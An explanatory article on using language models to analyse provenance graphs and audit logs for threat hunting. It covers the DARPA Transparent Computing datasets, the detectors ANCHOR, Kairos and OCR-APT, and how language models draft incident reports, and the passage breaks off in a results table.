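# Language models as analysts of provenance graphs for threat hunting

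## What a provenance graph records and what an analyst does with it

A provenance graph records cause and effect inside a computer. Its nodes are processes (programs as they run), files and network connections. Its edges are the events that link them, such as a program starting another program, reading a file, or sending data to a remote machine. Security analysts use these graphs to find out whether an intruder is active, how they got in, and what they touched afterwards.

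A single machine can add millions of edges to a provenance graph in a few days, nearly all of them recording routine activity. Researchers have therefore started giving parts of the graph to language models and asking them to judge whether the activity is malicious or to write an account of the attack.

Analysts usually hunt for an "advanced persistent threat", an intruder who works slowly over a long period, so each action blends into the machine's normal activity. Keromytis (2018), in *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release*, justifies recording causal links on the grounds that actions that look legitimate individually may look malicious once someone connects them.

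### From audit log to graph

A provenance graph is built from the audit log, the operating system's time-stamped record of events. A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data, and the kernel can log each request it handles. Windows and Linux both include this kind of logging.

Software then turns the log into a graph, with a node for each process, file and connection and a time-stamped edge for each event. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes a detection system whose graphs hold nine kinds of event. A process can start, close or clone another process; read, write, open or execute a file; and send or receive over a network socket. Each node also has a short piece of text, which gives the program's path, the file's path, or the addresses and ports at the two ends of the connection.

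Provenance graphs differ in which way their edges point. In Kairos, an edge runs from the process that acts to the object it acts on, so a "read" edge points from the process to the file, even though information flows from the file to the process. An analyst tracing causes has to follow the direction of information flow, which is how *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) defines its edges.

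All of this assumes that the log is accurate. Cheng and colleagues include the operating system and the audit software in their trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claims to hold, and they do not consider attacks on the kernel.

### An attack on a web server

A good example to carry along comes from an exercise that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran in April 2018. One of the target machines ran FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, together with an experimental recorder, CADETS, and researchers now use that name for the machine and its data as well. On 6 April the attackers came in through Nginx, a widely used web server. Cheng and colleagues and Shinde and Doshi both retell the attack, and their accounts together give this chain:

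1. Nginx receives data from the attacker's address, 81.49.200.166, and the attacker obtains a shell, which means the ability to run commands on the machine.
2. Through the shell the attacker downloads a malicious program, and a new file appears at `/tmp/vUgefal`.
3. The file runs as the process `vUgefal`, with root privileges, which give full control of the machine.
4. `vUgefal` tries to spread to the addresses 154.145.113.18 and 61.167.39.128 and succeeds only with 61.167.39.128.
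5. The attacker deletes `/tmp/vUgefal`.
6. The attacker downloads another malicious program to `/var/log/devc`.
7. The attacker tries to inject it into `sshd`, the process that handles remote logins, and fails.

The two accounts do not fit together perfectly. Only Shinde and Doshi mention the deletion and only Cheng and colleagues mention the attempts to spread, so the order of those two steps is a guess. Shinde and Doshi also list two servers from which the attacker controlled the machine, 78.205.235.65 and 200.36.109.214, which Cheng and colleagues do not mention. (All the addresses are fictional, since the exercise took place on an isolated network.) Shinde and Doshi treat the break-in through Nginx as giving root access, while Cheng and colleagues do not mention root until `vUgefal` runs. Both teams knew the answer in advance and still gave somewhat different accounts, so a language model's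 account that departs from the official one is not necessarily wrong.

### Tracing backward and forward

Suppose an analyst notices only the process `vUgefal`. The analyst can use backward tracing to find its causes. The process came from the file `/tmp/vUgefal`, which the attacker's shell wrote. The shell came from Nginx, which had just received data from 81.49.200.166. The analyst can then use forward tracing to find the effects of `vUgefal`, which leads to the machine at 61.167.39.128.

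Timestamps limit which edges a search can follow. Shinde and Doshi write the graph as G = ⟨N, E⟩, where N is the set of nodes and E is the set of time-stamped edges. Forward tracing from a node n at time t′ follows edges with timestamps t > t′, and backward tracing follows edges with t < t′. A chain of edges can represent cause and effect only if the timestamps also increase from each edge to the next. A connection that arrived at one o'clock cannot have affected a page that Nginx sent out at noon, even though both events involve the same Nginx node.

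Unfortunately, this rule removes much less than one would hope, because a process such as a web server runs for weeks and handles requests from all its clients. An ordinary audit log records that Nginx received a request and later wrote a file, but not whether the request led to the file. A cautious tracer therefore has to assume that any earlier input to the process may have influenced any later output. If a server receives 1,000 requests and then writes 1,000 files, there are a million possible pairs of cause and effect, and an attack may account for one of them. Each file then leads to every process that read it, and this growth in possible dependencies is called the dependency explosion.

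Tracing an attack can still leave a large graph. Shinde and Doshi started from a known malicious file, traced backward to a network connection, and then traced forward from there. For the Nginx attack of 6 April, this produced a graph of 8,394 nodes and 21,394 edges, in which they identified 18 actions by the attacker. Another attack on the same machine produced 196,502 nodes and 469,094 edges for 17 actions. These conditions were favourable because they knew which file to start from and had already cut the log down to the hours of the attack and removed redundant events.

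Rules that mark processes and files as untrusted can narrow the results of plain tracing. A process becomes untrusted if it reads from an untrusted connection, executes an untrusted file, or is the child of an untrusted process. A file becomes untrusted if an untrusted process writes to it. These rules help because most benign events are never marked. But like plain tracing, they have trouble with processes such as Nginx, because once Nginx is untrusted, so is every file it writes afterward. Many newer systems therefore start with an anomaly detector, a lighter statistical or neural model that scores how unusual events are to select which ones are examined.

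### Detection, investigation and hunting

Detection means raising an alert. On CADETS, a detector would only need to flag `vUgefal` as abnormal, without tracing where it came from.

An investigation starts from the alert. The analyst checks whether it is real, traces back to the point of entry and forward to the damage, and writes down what happened. A finished investigation should contain roughly the seven steps above.

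A threat hunter starts with a suspicion or a published report on how some group operates, rather than an alert, and searches the logs for traces of that activity. A hunter on DARPA's network might have checked whether any web server had recently written a file to `/tmp` and then run it. Poirot, a 2019 system, automated a version of this by taking a small graph of how a known piece of malware behaves and looking for a match in the provenance graph. Cheng and colleagues object that each such search takes minutes and succeeds only if the malware goes through its complete behaviour. Hunting overlaps with investigation, because a hunter who finds something must then investigate it.

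Investigation seems to be the laborious part. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that research detectors have nearly perfect reported accuracy, yet companies have still not adopted them. It cites a 2023 industrial survey that found the effort of interpreting the output to be a key obstacle. Given an anomaly score, or even a tidy subgraph (a small connected part of the provenance graph), a person still has to work out what happened and why it matters.

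Analysts report some of their findings as indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are concrete traces of an attack. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) lists external network addresses, suspicious or executable files, and processes that an attacker has probably exploited. Examples from CADETS include the address 81.49.200.166 and the files `/tmp/vUgefal` and `/var/log/devc`. Analysts can easily search for these traces on other machines, but an attacker can easily change them in the next attack.

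A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages of an attack. The list in *OCR-APT* has eight: initial compromise, internal reconnaissance, command and control, privilege escalation, lateral movement, maintaining persistence, data exfiltration and covering tracks. Few attacks include all eight. In the running example, the data from 81.49.200.166 belongs to initial compromise, and the deletion of `/tmp/vUgefal` belongs to covering tracks.

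MITRE ATT&CK is a much longer catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as privilege escalation, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Shinde and Doshi turned several entries into small graph patterns that a program can search for. Their pattern for privilege escalation, a privileged process that executes an untrusted file, fits step 3 of the chain.

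### The DARPA datasets

Companies rarely publish the logs of real break-ins, so most measurements in this field rest on a few staged attacks. The best known come from DARPA's Transparent Computing program, which aimed to make the inner workings of computers visible enough to catch intruders who move slowly. Five teams built recorders, called CADETS, ClearScope, FiveDirections, THEIA and TRACE. In *Casual, Adaptive, Distributed, and Efficient Tracing System (CADETS)*, Strnad, Messiter and colleagues (2019) report on the development of CADETS, the FreeBSD recorder, from June 2015 to June 2019, partly at the defence company BAE Systems.

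Keromytis, who managed the program, describes the April 2018 exercise, which was labelled E3 because it was the third of five planned "engagements". Each recorder was to have its own machine. After a period of scripted, harmless activity, a separate team took control of the test range and imitated known and new attackers while the harmless activity continued in the background. The attackers worked roughly nine to five on weekdays so that the teams with detection systems could have people monitoring them. Afterwards the attacking team wrote a ground-truth report with its actions and the indicators that should be in the data, "but are not always", according to Keromytis. DARPA put everything in the public domain in September 2018, warning that research prototypes had produced it and that it was "practically guaranteed to be imperfect". FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry *DARPA TC3* lists the compressed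 download as 115 gigabytes.

The fifth engagement, E5, took place in May 2019, and DARPA released its data in 2020. It contains another Nginx attack on FreeBSD, on two machines over two days, which Zheng and colleagues use as a case study. OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber) is a separate DARPA dataset from September 2019 that resembles a company network more closely. According to Aly and colleagues, it covers 1,000 Windows machines over seven days, with only harmless activity on four days and attacks mixed in on the other three.

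Malicious nodes are rare in all of these, but their share varies considerably depending on who counts them. The table gives the counts in *OCR-APT* for six machines and the share of malicious nodes calculated from those counts.

| Machine | Nodes | Edges | Malicious nodes | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 696,370 | 8.66 million | 12,810 | 1.8% |
| E3 TRACE | 2.48 million | 6.98 million | 67,380 | 2.7% |
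| E3 THEIA | 642,560 | 18.82 million | 25,320 | 3.9% |
| OpTC 201 | 788,240 | 5.84 million | 71 | 0.009% |
| OpTC 501 | 1.14 million | 8.29 million | 418 | 0.04% |
| OpTC 51 | 720,400 | 4.98 million | 200 | 0.03% |

Aly and colleagues write that malicious nodes make up less than 0.01% on average, but this does not match their own figures for the three E3 machines. Other counts for E3 are far lower. Cheng and colleagues found about 3,119 attack-related entries among 32.4 million in the THEIA log, or one in ten thousand. In *HIDBench*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) cut the CADETS log down to the attack plus an equal stretch of time on either side, and still had only 52 malicious events among 39,198.

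Part of the gap arises because some papers count nodes and others count events. Much of the rest probably comes from labelling. Sun and colleagues mark only what the official reports describe, and they note that other label sets also include neighbours up to several steps away from malicious nodes. *PIDSMaker* (2026) begins to address these inconsistencies by distributing a common set of labels and preprocessing code, though *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) found no public audit of the E5 labels that earlier evaluations used.

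### What a language model might add

A person reading the seven steps on CADETS can infer a lot from the names alone. `/tmp` holds temporary files, and any program may write there. A file there that has a nonsense name and runs as root is suspicious. `/var/log` is for logs, so an executable doesn't belong there. `sshd` handles remote logins, so an intruder would want to get inside it.

Anomaly detectors use little of this information. Kairos converts each path into a list of numbers, with similar paths getting similar numbers. This preserves the fact that `/var/log/devc` is near the log files, but not the fact that it doesn't belong there. Aly and colleagues withhold paths and addresses from their detector because it may come to rely on particular names, which attackers can change at will. They give this text only to the language model that reads the detector's output.

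Language models are trained on manuals, forum threads and incident reports, which gives them some of the analyst's background knowledge. Sun and colleagues identify this knowledge of attack patterns as the models' strength for the task, and the limited amount of text they can process at once as a weakness. In their setup, the models process command lines first, because a network event that contains little more than an address is harder to classify.

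Names are limited evidence. The attacker on CADETS could have picked a dull filename instead of `vUgefal`. That name also appears in published papers about the dataset, so a model might recognise it rather than reason about it, though Sun and colleagues checked the outputs by hand for signs of this and saw none. Even a clear name may not show whether an activity is malicious. One harmless subgraph that Kairos flagged on CADETS shows `wget`, a standard download tool, fetching files from the internet. The graph doesn't record whether the address is on a blocklist or what the download was, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that an administrator look up the address or ask the user.

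Researchers applied language models to related security tasks before applying them to provenance graphs. Kairos, which appeared in 2023, produced a small summary graph for a human to read. That same year, other researchers tried language models on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, and in 2024 several groups used them to extract structured facts from written threat reports, as Aly and colleagues recount. Raconteur, also from 2024, uses a language model to explain shell commands. By March 2025, OmniSec had applied language models directly to intrusion detection on provenance graphs, supplying them with retrieved background knowledge. Sun and colleagues judge that the models still played a limited part in OmniSec and similar designs.

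*OCR-APT* followed later in 2025. Zheng and colleagues call it the first complete system to pass a detector's subgraphs to a language model and get back a report organized by attack stage. It ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues published *HIDBench*, which tests nine models on the same detection task using E3, E5 and a third dataset. Zheng and colleagues presented their own system, ANCHOR, later that year. They had reviewed the reports released with *OCR-APT* and found ordinary FreeBSD housekeeping described as an attack.

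## Choosing which part of the graph the model reads

The copy of the CADETS data that Aly and colleagues use has 8.66 million edges. Each edge, written as a short line of text with the process, the kind of event, the object and the time, takes roughly 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The whole graph would come to about 260 million tokens. A model that can take in a million tokens at once would have to read it in about 260 parts, and the steps of the Nginx attack could fall into different parts.

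Zheng and colleagues paid about 15 cents per million input tokens, including the cost of output, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model. At that rate, one pass over the 260 million tokens of the CADETS graph would cost about 39 dollars, which is affordable for one suspicious machine but not for a thousand machines every day. The harder problem is that nearly all of those tokens describe harmless activity.

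A longer context window lets the model read more text at once, but this helps only partly. In *HyperGLLM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues tested longer windows on logs from the security software that companies install on staff computers. More than 80% of their samples exceed a million tokens, and malicious events make up less than 5% of a sample on average. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to identify the kind of malicious behaviour in a log or label the log harmless. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the model raised false alarms on 21.57% of the harmless samples. Extending the window to about a million tokens reduced this to 14.89%. A much larger model might do better, but they did not train one.

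HyperGLLM instead compresses the log before the model reads it. A small network turns each event into a vector (a list of numbers), and a clustering step groups similar events at six levels of detail, from 8 groups to 48. The model receives one vector per group, so 168 vectors replace a million or more tokens. The false alarm rate fell to 1.67%, and the system still caught 99.89% of malicious samples.

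Tuning may explain part of that gain, because accuracy at telling malicious from harmless samples was about 99% with six levels of detail but about 94% with five or seven. On ATLASv2, a small public dataset from two Windows machines, the false alarm rate was 19%. The model also outputs only the name of a behaviour. A vector that stands for hundreds of events doesn't show an analyst which file to look at, so an investigation still needs a model that reads the actual events and a way to select them.

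### Turning raw logs into a graph

Selection begins when software builds the graph, because later steps cannot use an event that never became an edge. Programmers usually write regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns, to extract the process, file and event type from each log line. A software update that changes the log format can break these expressions.

Ghosh, Klair and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation*, describe Auto-Prov, which uses language models to write these patterns. The models read only a tiny sample of the log:

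1. Auto-Prov takes a varied sample of log lines from each stretch of time, such as an hour, and groups the lines that have a similar format.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads a few lines from each group. It summarizes each line, then extracts the processes, files and addresses involved, the type of event and its direction. It works out the direction seven times and Auto-Prov keeps the most common answer.
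3. LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, writes a regular expression for each field that GPT-4o extracted.
4. Ordinary software applies these expressions to the full stream of logs.

Auto-Prov also labels each node with its function, such as "document editor", because the same action can be suspicious for one program and routine for another. A document editor opening a command line is often a sign of a break-in, while a Windows service host does so routinely. LLaMA-3 infers the function from the node's name and path. When it can't, Auto-Prov finds the labelled node whose direct interactions are most similar and copies its label. Auto-Prov used this fallback for only 11 entities with LLaMA-3, compared with 687 with Qwen-2 and more than 3,800 with DeepSeek-R1.

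The fallback seems risky when the program is malware. Ghosh and colleagues point out that malware contacting its operator's server and an automatic updater can produce similar traffic, so a program with a meaningless name, like `vUgefal`, could be labeled as an updater.

The Auto-Prov paper tests its graphs by training four existing anomaly detectors on them and measuring AUC-ROC, the probability that a detector scores a malicious item above a harmless one (0.5 is chance). On E3 THEIA, the average over the four detectors rose from 0.68 with hand-written rules to 0.86 with Auto-Prov. The paper reports this gain as 0.23 rather than 0.18, which matches its own results only if Kairos, the detector that gained least, is left out. But a stricter measure, which depends on how many of the top-ranked items are malicious, stayed below 0.02 out of 1 on every THEIA attack, so an analyst reading the top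 of the list would still have to discard most of it.

The labels and the new graphs seem to depend on each other. The table gives AUC-ROC for the OCR-APT detector on the two THEIA attacks.

| Graph | Firefox backdoor | Malicious browser extension |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Hand-written rules, with labels | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Auto-Prov | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Auto-Prov, with labels | 0.96 | 0.83 |

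Ghosh and colleagues think that the hand-written rules miss valid connections and that labels amplify the resulting noise. This is plausible, but they judge the graphs by how well detectors perform on them rather than by checking the edges against the logs.

They also use the labels when LLaMA-3 summarizes the activity that a detector has flagged. In one test, they replaced file and process names with random strings and used three other language models to check whether the reasoning in the summaries still fitted MITRE's descriptions of attackers' tactics. The share of correct reasoning stayed above 0.8. They didn't run the test without the labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels helped.

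### Nodes, subgraphs or time windows

Once the graph exists, an anomaly detector picks out the suspicious parts, and detectors differ in how large a part they flag. Some, such as Unicorn, give the entire graph a single score. Aly and colleagues object that an alarm on a whole graph can cover millions of nodes. Such an alarm doesn't narrow down what a language model should read.

MAGIC, Flash and VELOX flag individual nodes. On CADETS, a perfect detector of this kind might return `vUgefal`, `/var/log/devc` and 81.49.200.166, without the events that connect them. A language model could guess from the names what happened, but it would have no evidence for the order of events or for what caused what.

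Subgraphs keep the connections between nodes. OCR-APT builds subgraphs by joining anomalous nodes through their direct neighbours, and Orthrus traces backward and forward from each anomalous node. According to Zheng and colleagues, Orthrus cuts the nodes a person must inspect from thousands to between 41 and 123. Subgraphs still mix harmless events with malicious ones, and a model may have to work out the order of an attack from hundreds of edges.

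Another option is to flag windows of time. A 15-minute window has a clear beginning and end, but it contains everything the machine did in that time, and a patient attacker will be active in several windows. Kairos therefore links suspicious windows into queues and extracts smaller summary graphs from them.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a language model needs evidence with causal links, clear time limits and continuity from one window to the next. They rate nine earlier systems and find that none offers all three. The ratings are open to dispute, since they fail Kairos on time limits even though it works in time windows.

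### How ANCHOR selects evidence

Zheng and colleagues' system, ANCHOR, also works in 15-minute windows. It first trains a neural network on harmless logs to predict the type of each event from the two nodes it connects. The loss L(e) measures the network's error on an event e, and is high when the network gave the correct type a low probability.

Some types of event are hard to predict even when they are harmless. On CADETS, the median loss for harmless events is about 0.08 for reading a file and about 6.48 for receiving network data. These losses mean that the neural network gave the right answer a probability of about 92% and 0.15%, respectively. A single threshold between these values would flag most ordinary network events and could miss a very unusual file read.

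ANCHOR therefore sets a separate threshold for each type of event r in each window W:

τ(W, r) = μ(W, r) + k · σ(W, r)

Here μ is the mean loss for that type of event in that window, σ is the standard deviation, and k is a constant that Zheng and colleagues set using harmless data. An event is suspicious if its loss is above the threshold for its type. The window's score is the average loss of its suspicious events. A weakness of this formula is that many malicious events of the same type in one window raise μ and σ, and so raise the threshold they have to exceed.

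The second ingredient is rarity. For each suspicious event, ANCHOR forms two keys. One combines the source node, the type of event and the role "source", and the other does the same for the destination. It then counts the harmless windows in which each key appeared:

IDF(key) = log(N / max(df(key), 1))

N is the number of harmless windows used for calibration, and df(key) is the number that contain the key. Suppose the calibration covers one day, or 96 windows. If Nginx sends network data in all 96, the key for Nginx as a sender scores log(96/96) = 0. If no process executed `/tmp/vUgefal` that day, the key for executing that file scores log(96/1), or about 4.6. Because the key includes the event type and the role, a common program like Nginx can still score highly for doing something it rarely does, such as starting a shell.

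ANCHOR then links windows that share a rare key from a suspicious event. It also adds the windows in between if the gap is short, for example 30 minutes, because an attacker may do little between two steps. The linked windows form a queue, whose score is the sum of the window scores. Queues that score above a further threshold go to the analyst model, the language model that judges the evidence. The analyst model reads a queue in fragments, each containing one process and its direct neighbours. It also reads its own earlier findings and a record of normal behaviour on the machine.

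On E3 CADETS, ANCHOR flagged all four windows that contained an attack and none of the 177 harmless ones. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the separate thresholds with one global threshold, the system still caught all four attack windows but also flagged 124 harmless ones, so only 3% of its alarms were correct. This comparison overstates the effect of the thresholds, because the variant also used a simpler rarity score based on the node alone. The perfect result also depended on the choice of neural network, as three of the four alternatives produced between 8 and 11 false alarms each.

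On the other five datasets, ANCHOR flagged between 1 and 13 harmless windows. It caught every attack window on four of them but missed three out of ten on E3 THEIA. One of the missed windows showed little more than a malware connection being maintained and then lost. In the other two, the attacker had switched to new programs and files, so no rare key linked these windows to the rest of the attack. An attacker could do this deliberately, since choosing a new filename is easy, although a shared process or network address might still reveal the link.

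### Six detectors and one analyst model

A detector can flag the right windows and still leave out events an investigator needs. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the output of five other detectors to the same analyst model, with the same record of normal behaviour. They measured IoC coverage, the share of an attack's known indicators that the investigation recovers. They ran MAGIC and Flash on only two of the six datasets.

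| Dataset | ANCHOR | Kairos | Orthrus | VELOX | MAGIC | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 14/16 | 13/16 | 12/16 | 10/16 | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| E5 CADETS | 13/15 | 14/15 | 10/15 | 9/15 | – | – |
| E3 THEIA | 7/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0/7 |
| E5 THEIA | 10/14 | 10/14 | 8/14 | 7/14 | – | – |
| E3 ClearScope | 3/14 | 2/14 | 2/14 | 1/14 | – | – |
| E5 ClearScope | 7/18 | 6/18 | 1/18 | 0/18 | – | – |

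The choice of detector clearly affects how many indicators the model recovers. Over all six datasets, the same model recovered 54 of 84 indicators from ANCHOR's selection, 48 from that of Kairos, an older system, and 31 from VELOX's. Four of the six indicators in ANCHOR's lead over Kairos come from E3 THEIA, and on the other five datasets the totals are 47 and 45 out of 77. All the detectors did badly on ClearScope, an Android system where most of the indicators are traces of short-lived apps.

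The test also provides little evidence about whether nodes, subgraphs or queues are the best format. Zheng and colleagues used each detector only to choose windows and starting processes, and then built the same kind of fragment around every process, which discarded the subgraphs that Kairos and Orthrus had constructed. The table therefore mostly compares how well each detector picks out windows and starting processes.

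Giving the model more to read does not reliably help it recover more indicators. On a day of CADETS logs, ANCHOR's selection took 4.46 million input tokens and about 247,000 output tokens and cost $0.67, and the model recovered 14 of the 16 indicators. With Orthrus's selection on CADETS, it recovered 12 from only 119,000 input tokens, at a cost of $0.02. On THEIA, ANCHOR's selection took 8.84 million input tokens and 431,000 output tokens and cost $1.31. Flash's selection on THEIA cost $1.03, and the model recovered no indicators from it.

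These sums are small for one machine, but for a network of 1,000 machines like CADETS, ANCHOR's selection would cost about 670 dollars a day and Orthrus's about 21. A company might reasonably use Orthrus's selection on every machine and save ANCHOR's for machines that already look suspicious.

### What the graph leaves out

All these methods select from a graph, but *LADE*, by Gwak, Strier and colleagues, argues that the graph may already have lost the most telling evidence. The paper is especially concerned with attackers who "live off the land", using legitimate tools already on the machine. The only sign of such an attack may be an odd option in a command, which is lost if the graph records only that a process wrote to a file.

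Audit logs also don't record commands that the shell carries out itself, though they can record commands that start a program. If an attacker deletes a file with PowerShell's own delete command, the graph can show that PowerShell deleted the file, but not the script that ran the command.

Part of the objection is too strong. Gwak and colleagues write that the DARPA E3 and E5 logs have no field for command lines, but Zheng and colleagues report keeping the command line for each process in those datasets. The point about commands inside the shell still holds.

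Gwak and colleagues propose having the model read the commands and scripts directly, in chronological order. Their system, LADE, first checks whether a sequence contains an attack, then identifies the commands that belong to it, and finally matches them to MITRE ATT&CK techniques. A sequence counts as an attack only if it contains steps that are demonstrably connected, such as one command creating a file that a later command runs. A provenance graph records much the same causal link, but here the model has to find it in the text.

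Some sequences are too long for the models, so LADE splits them into segments and carries a running summary from each segment to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 80% of the sequences that fitted into its context window, but only three of the six that did not. Gwak and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose detail. However, gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, did slightly better on split sequences than on whole ones (89% against 84%), and there were too few split sequences for either result to mean much.

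A clearer finding is that every model with reported results became less accurate as the proportion of harmless commands rose. gpt-oss-120B was right 97% of the time in sequences with two harmless commands for each malicious one, but 80% of the time with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 96% to 86%. On AVIATOR, a more realistic dataset of simulated attacks where the typical ratio is 42 to 1, the four models scored between 78% and 85%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that command logs need a selection step too.

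Gwak and colleagues compare language models with one another, not with a graph-based system on the same attack, so it remains unclear how much the lost detail matters. Command logs also miss what a program does without issuing commands. Once `vUgefal` was running on CADETS, for example, it could open connections and write files that only the audit log would record.

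## From subgraph to written incident report

After a detector narrows the graph to its suspicious parts, the analyst model still has to turn thousands of events into an account that a person can act on. Aly and colleagues published the procedure and prompts of their system, OCR-APT, so readers can follow each step. OCR-APT writes a report on each suspicious subgraph, merges the reports into one, and then looks up more evidence about the most important indicators.

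### Building the subgraphs

OCR-APT's detector describes each node by its behaviour and ignores its name. It measures the proportion of the node's actions that are reads, writes, connections and so on, as well as the shortest, longest and average gaps between actions. The gaps matter because processes in a slow attack tend to sit idle for longer than harmless ones. A graph neural network then combines each node's measurements with those of its neighbours to produce a vector for the node. A second model learns a sphere that encloses most of the vectors of harmless nodes. The detector treats nodes outside the sphere as anomalous and scores them by their distance from its centre.

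The next steps join the anomalous nodes into subgraphs:

1. OCR-APT queries a graph database for the direct connections between anomalous nodes and for the immediate neighbours of each one.
2. It takes the 15 highest-scoring nodes of each type (process, file, connection and so on) as starting points.
3. From each starting point it follows edges in both directions and keeps only the paths that lead to other anomalous nodes. A harmless node stays in only if it links anomalous ones.
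4. If a subgraph has more than 5,000 edges, OCR-APT splits it into groups of closely connected nodes.
5. It removes duplicates, adds up the anomaly scores in each subgraph, and discards any subgraph with a total below 10.

On CADETS, for example, the detector might classify Nginx as normal because it behaves like a web server most of the time. Nginx would still appear in the subgraph if it linked two anomalous nodes, `vUgefal` and 81.49.200.166.

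Aly and colleagues also tried including neighbours two steps away. On THEIA, this reduced missed malicious nodes from 5 to 2, but false alarms rose from 0 to about 21,500, so they kept to one step.

Splitting a large subgraph can drop the edges between the groups. Aly and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the model summarizes every group and later merges the summaries. But a dropped edge might be the one that links the break-in to everything that followed, and the model would then have to guess the connection. Two separate attacks that go through the same process, such as Nginx, can also end up in one subgraph, and Aly and colleagues acknowledge that this may confuse the report.

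### Writing events as sentences

OCR-APT then serializes each subgraph by writing its edges as a chronological list of sentences. Each sentence gives the names of the two nodes, the action and the time. To save tokens, it shortens timestamps from microseconds to seconds and merges identical actions within a second into one sentence with a count.

Part of the result for the Nginx attack might look like the sample below. The times, counts and `sshd` line are invented, and the wording imitates the logs in OCR-APT's published reports.

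```
2018-04-06 11:20:14  nginx RECEIVE the flow: 81.49.200.166 (3 times)
2018-04-06 11:21:02  sh WRITE the file: /tmp/vUgefal (12 times)
2018-04-06 11:21:40  sh EXECUTE the file: /tmp/vUgefal
2018-04-06 11:21:52  sshd READ the file: /lib/libc.so.7 (2 times)
2018-04-06 11:22:05  vUgefal CONNECT the flow: 61.167.39.128
```

Merging loses some information about order. Suppose `vUgefal` reads a file, sends data to a remote address and reads the file again, all within a second. The merged text has one sentence for both reads, so it no longer shows that the data was sent between them. An analyst trying to establish whether the file was stolen would want to know that.

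The real text for CADETS was probably less tidy than the sample. Aly and colleagues report that log-parsing problems left out process attributes on CADETS and file attributes on THEIA, which they give as the main reason the reports on the DARPA E3 machines missed some attack stages. A sentence without the name `vUgefal` gives a language model very little information.

OCR-APT splits the serialized text into short passages and indexes them so that the model can retrieve the relevant ones, which means the model may never read some events. At about 30 tokens per edge, a subgraph of 5,000 edges would take 150,000 tokens before merging. But when Zheng and colleagues reran OCR-APT on CADETS with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the whole investigation used only about 42,000 input tokens and cost less than a cent. Merging may explain much of the difference, and many subgraphs may be far smaller than the limit,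 but retrieval could also leave out evidence that the detector had correctly selected.

### Extracting, checking and summarizing

The analyst model in the main experiments is GPT-4o-mini. Its instructions define the eight attack stages and the kinds of indicator to look for, and tell it to use only details from the document. It handles one subgraph at a time:

1. **Extraction.** The model returns a list of indicators. For the sample above, it might return `81.49.200.166`, `/tmp/vUgefal`, `vUgefal`, `61.167.39.128` and `malicious.exe`.
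2. **Filtering.** Ordinary software deletes any indicator that does not appear in the serialized text. Here it would delete `malicious.exe`.
3. **Summary.** The model receives the serialized text again, along with the four remaining indicators, and writes a report.
4. **Reset.** OCR-APT clears the model's memory so that details from one subgraph do not leak into the report on the next.

For example, a summary might read: "Nginx received data from 81.49.200.166 at 11:20. A shell then wrote and ran `/tmp/vUgefal`, and the resulting process contacted 61.167.39.128. This suggests initial compromise followed by lateral movement."

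Once every subgraph has a report, the model extracts indicators for each attack stage from all the reports. OCR-APT filters these lists too, and the model uses them to write one comprehensive report. To extract the indicators, OCR-APT prompts the model for the three highest-priority indicators of a given stage from each report, even though that stage may not have occurred, such as data exfiltration in an attack where nothing was stolen. The model could return an empty list, but the prompt probably encourages it to find something.

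The last step fetches more context. A second language model, acting as a judge, reads the comprehensive report and picks the most important network address, process and file. In the running example, these might be 81.49.200.166, `vUgefal` and `/var/log/devc`. OCR-APT looks up each one in the graph database and retrieves the anomalous nodes next to it. It then serializes, extracts, filters and summarizes this new evidence as before, and the model adds it to the report.

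This step can make up for some of the detector's mistakes. On OpTC machine 51, the attackers used a doctored update to make a text editor download a malicious program along with genuine updates. The detector did not flag the program, but the report identified it and the server that controlled it, because the model looked around the indicators it already had.

### One prompt or many

Before adopting this long procedure, Aly and colleagues gave the model a subgraph and a single prompt for the full report. The resulting reports left out attack stages and indicators and included details that were not in the evidence. They then instructed the model to reason step by step. The new reports were more coherent and covered more stages, but still contained invented details.

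They later compared the finished system with a version that uses one step-by-step prompt, without separate extraction and filtering. The single-prompt version again found fewer stages and frequently produced entities absent from the graph, including `malicious.exe`, `suspicious_process.exe` and `vulnerable_service.exe`. A human analyst might quickly spot these names because they read like textbook placeholders, but an invented network address would be much harder to notice.

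Splitting the task probably helped because the model had less to do at once, which made it less likely to overlook a stage, and because the intermediate results were lists, which a simple program can compare with the evidence. A finished report is harder to check because it mixes names with interpretation. Step-by-step reasoning alone had not stopped the model from inventing details, so the filter seems largely responsible for removing them.

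It is hard to be more precise because the comparison removed several steps at once, and Aly and colleagues give no counts for the single prompt. Testing a version that kept the separate steps but removed the filter would have shown how often the model still invents indicators when given a small task.

### Results by machine

Aly and colleagues compared their system's reports with DARPA's official accounts of the attacks. They also ran the system with Llama 3 8B, which is small enough to run on a computer with an 8-gigabyte graphics card. A company might prefer a local model because it keeps its logs on its own computers. The table shows how many of the official indicators and attack stages each model's reports contain.

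| Machine | Indicators, GPT-4o-mini | Indicators, Llama 3 8B | Stages, GPT-4o-mini | Stages, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 11/16 | 10/16 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
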